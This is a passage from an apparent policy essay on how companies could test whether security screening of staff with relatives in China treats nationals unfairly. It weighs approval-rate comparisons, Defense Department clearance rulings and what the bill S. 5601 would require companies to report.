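Nationals do worse under every policy, so the company has to compare people with similar exposure to find out whether nationality itself is the reason. When it weighs each case, it approves 60% of people with relatives there, whatever their citizenship. When it distrusts nationals, it approves 10% of nationals with relatives there and 80% of non-nationals with relatives there. The ten nationals without relatives there are a simpler test, because a company that rejects most of them is reacting to something other than family.

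The middle policy is harder to classify. It treats people with the same exposure alike, but it excludes four-fifths of the nationals, so for most of them it would feel no different from a nationality bar. Whether a screen works this way depends on how often a flag leads to a refusal, so the company should record the outcome of each flag and whether it tried conditions before refusing.

Approval rates leave out people who never apply. A manager who expects a refusal may not nominate a Chinese researcher, and the researcher may decide the questionnaire isn't worth the trouble. The company should therefore also track nominations, withdrawals and how long each decision takes. Exposure can differ within a group, since a relative who is a retired teacher and one who is a provincial official aren't equally easy to threaten. Groups at a single developer will also often be too small for firm conclusions,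 but several companies could pool anonymous figures through an outside auditor.

The Defense Department publishes decisions in contested security clearance cases, which are a possible source of evidence. The applicant with ties to Afghanistan who won access had asked for a hearing, according to the Department of Defense. In another case, from the Department of Defense (2018), an applicant facing a foreign-influence concern chose a decision on the written record and lost. A researcher could count the outcomes by the country where the relatives live to see how often applicants with family in China meet the heavy burden. The count would leave out the easy approvals that never reach a judge. It also couldn't isolate the effect of the applicants' own nationality, because applicants for a full clearance must be American.

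Companies have a reason not to collect approval rates by nationality. If the rates showed that employees of one nationality were approved less often than colleagues equally exposed to coercion, a rejected employee could use them in a lawsuit. Published accounts of S. 5601 list policies, access and incidents among the things companies would report, but not these rates. Adding them would give the Pentagon evidence about whether a neutral screen is neutral in practice. It would also mean that the most careful companies were no longer the only ones with records that could be used against them in court.
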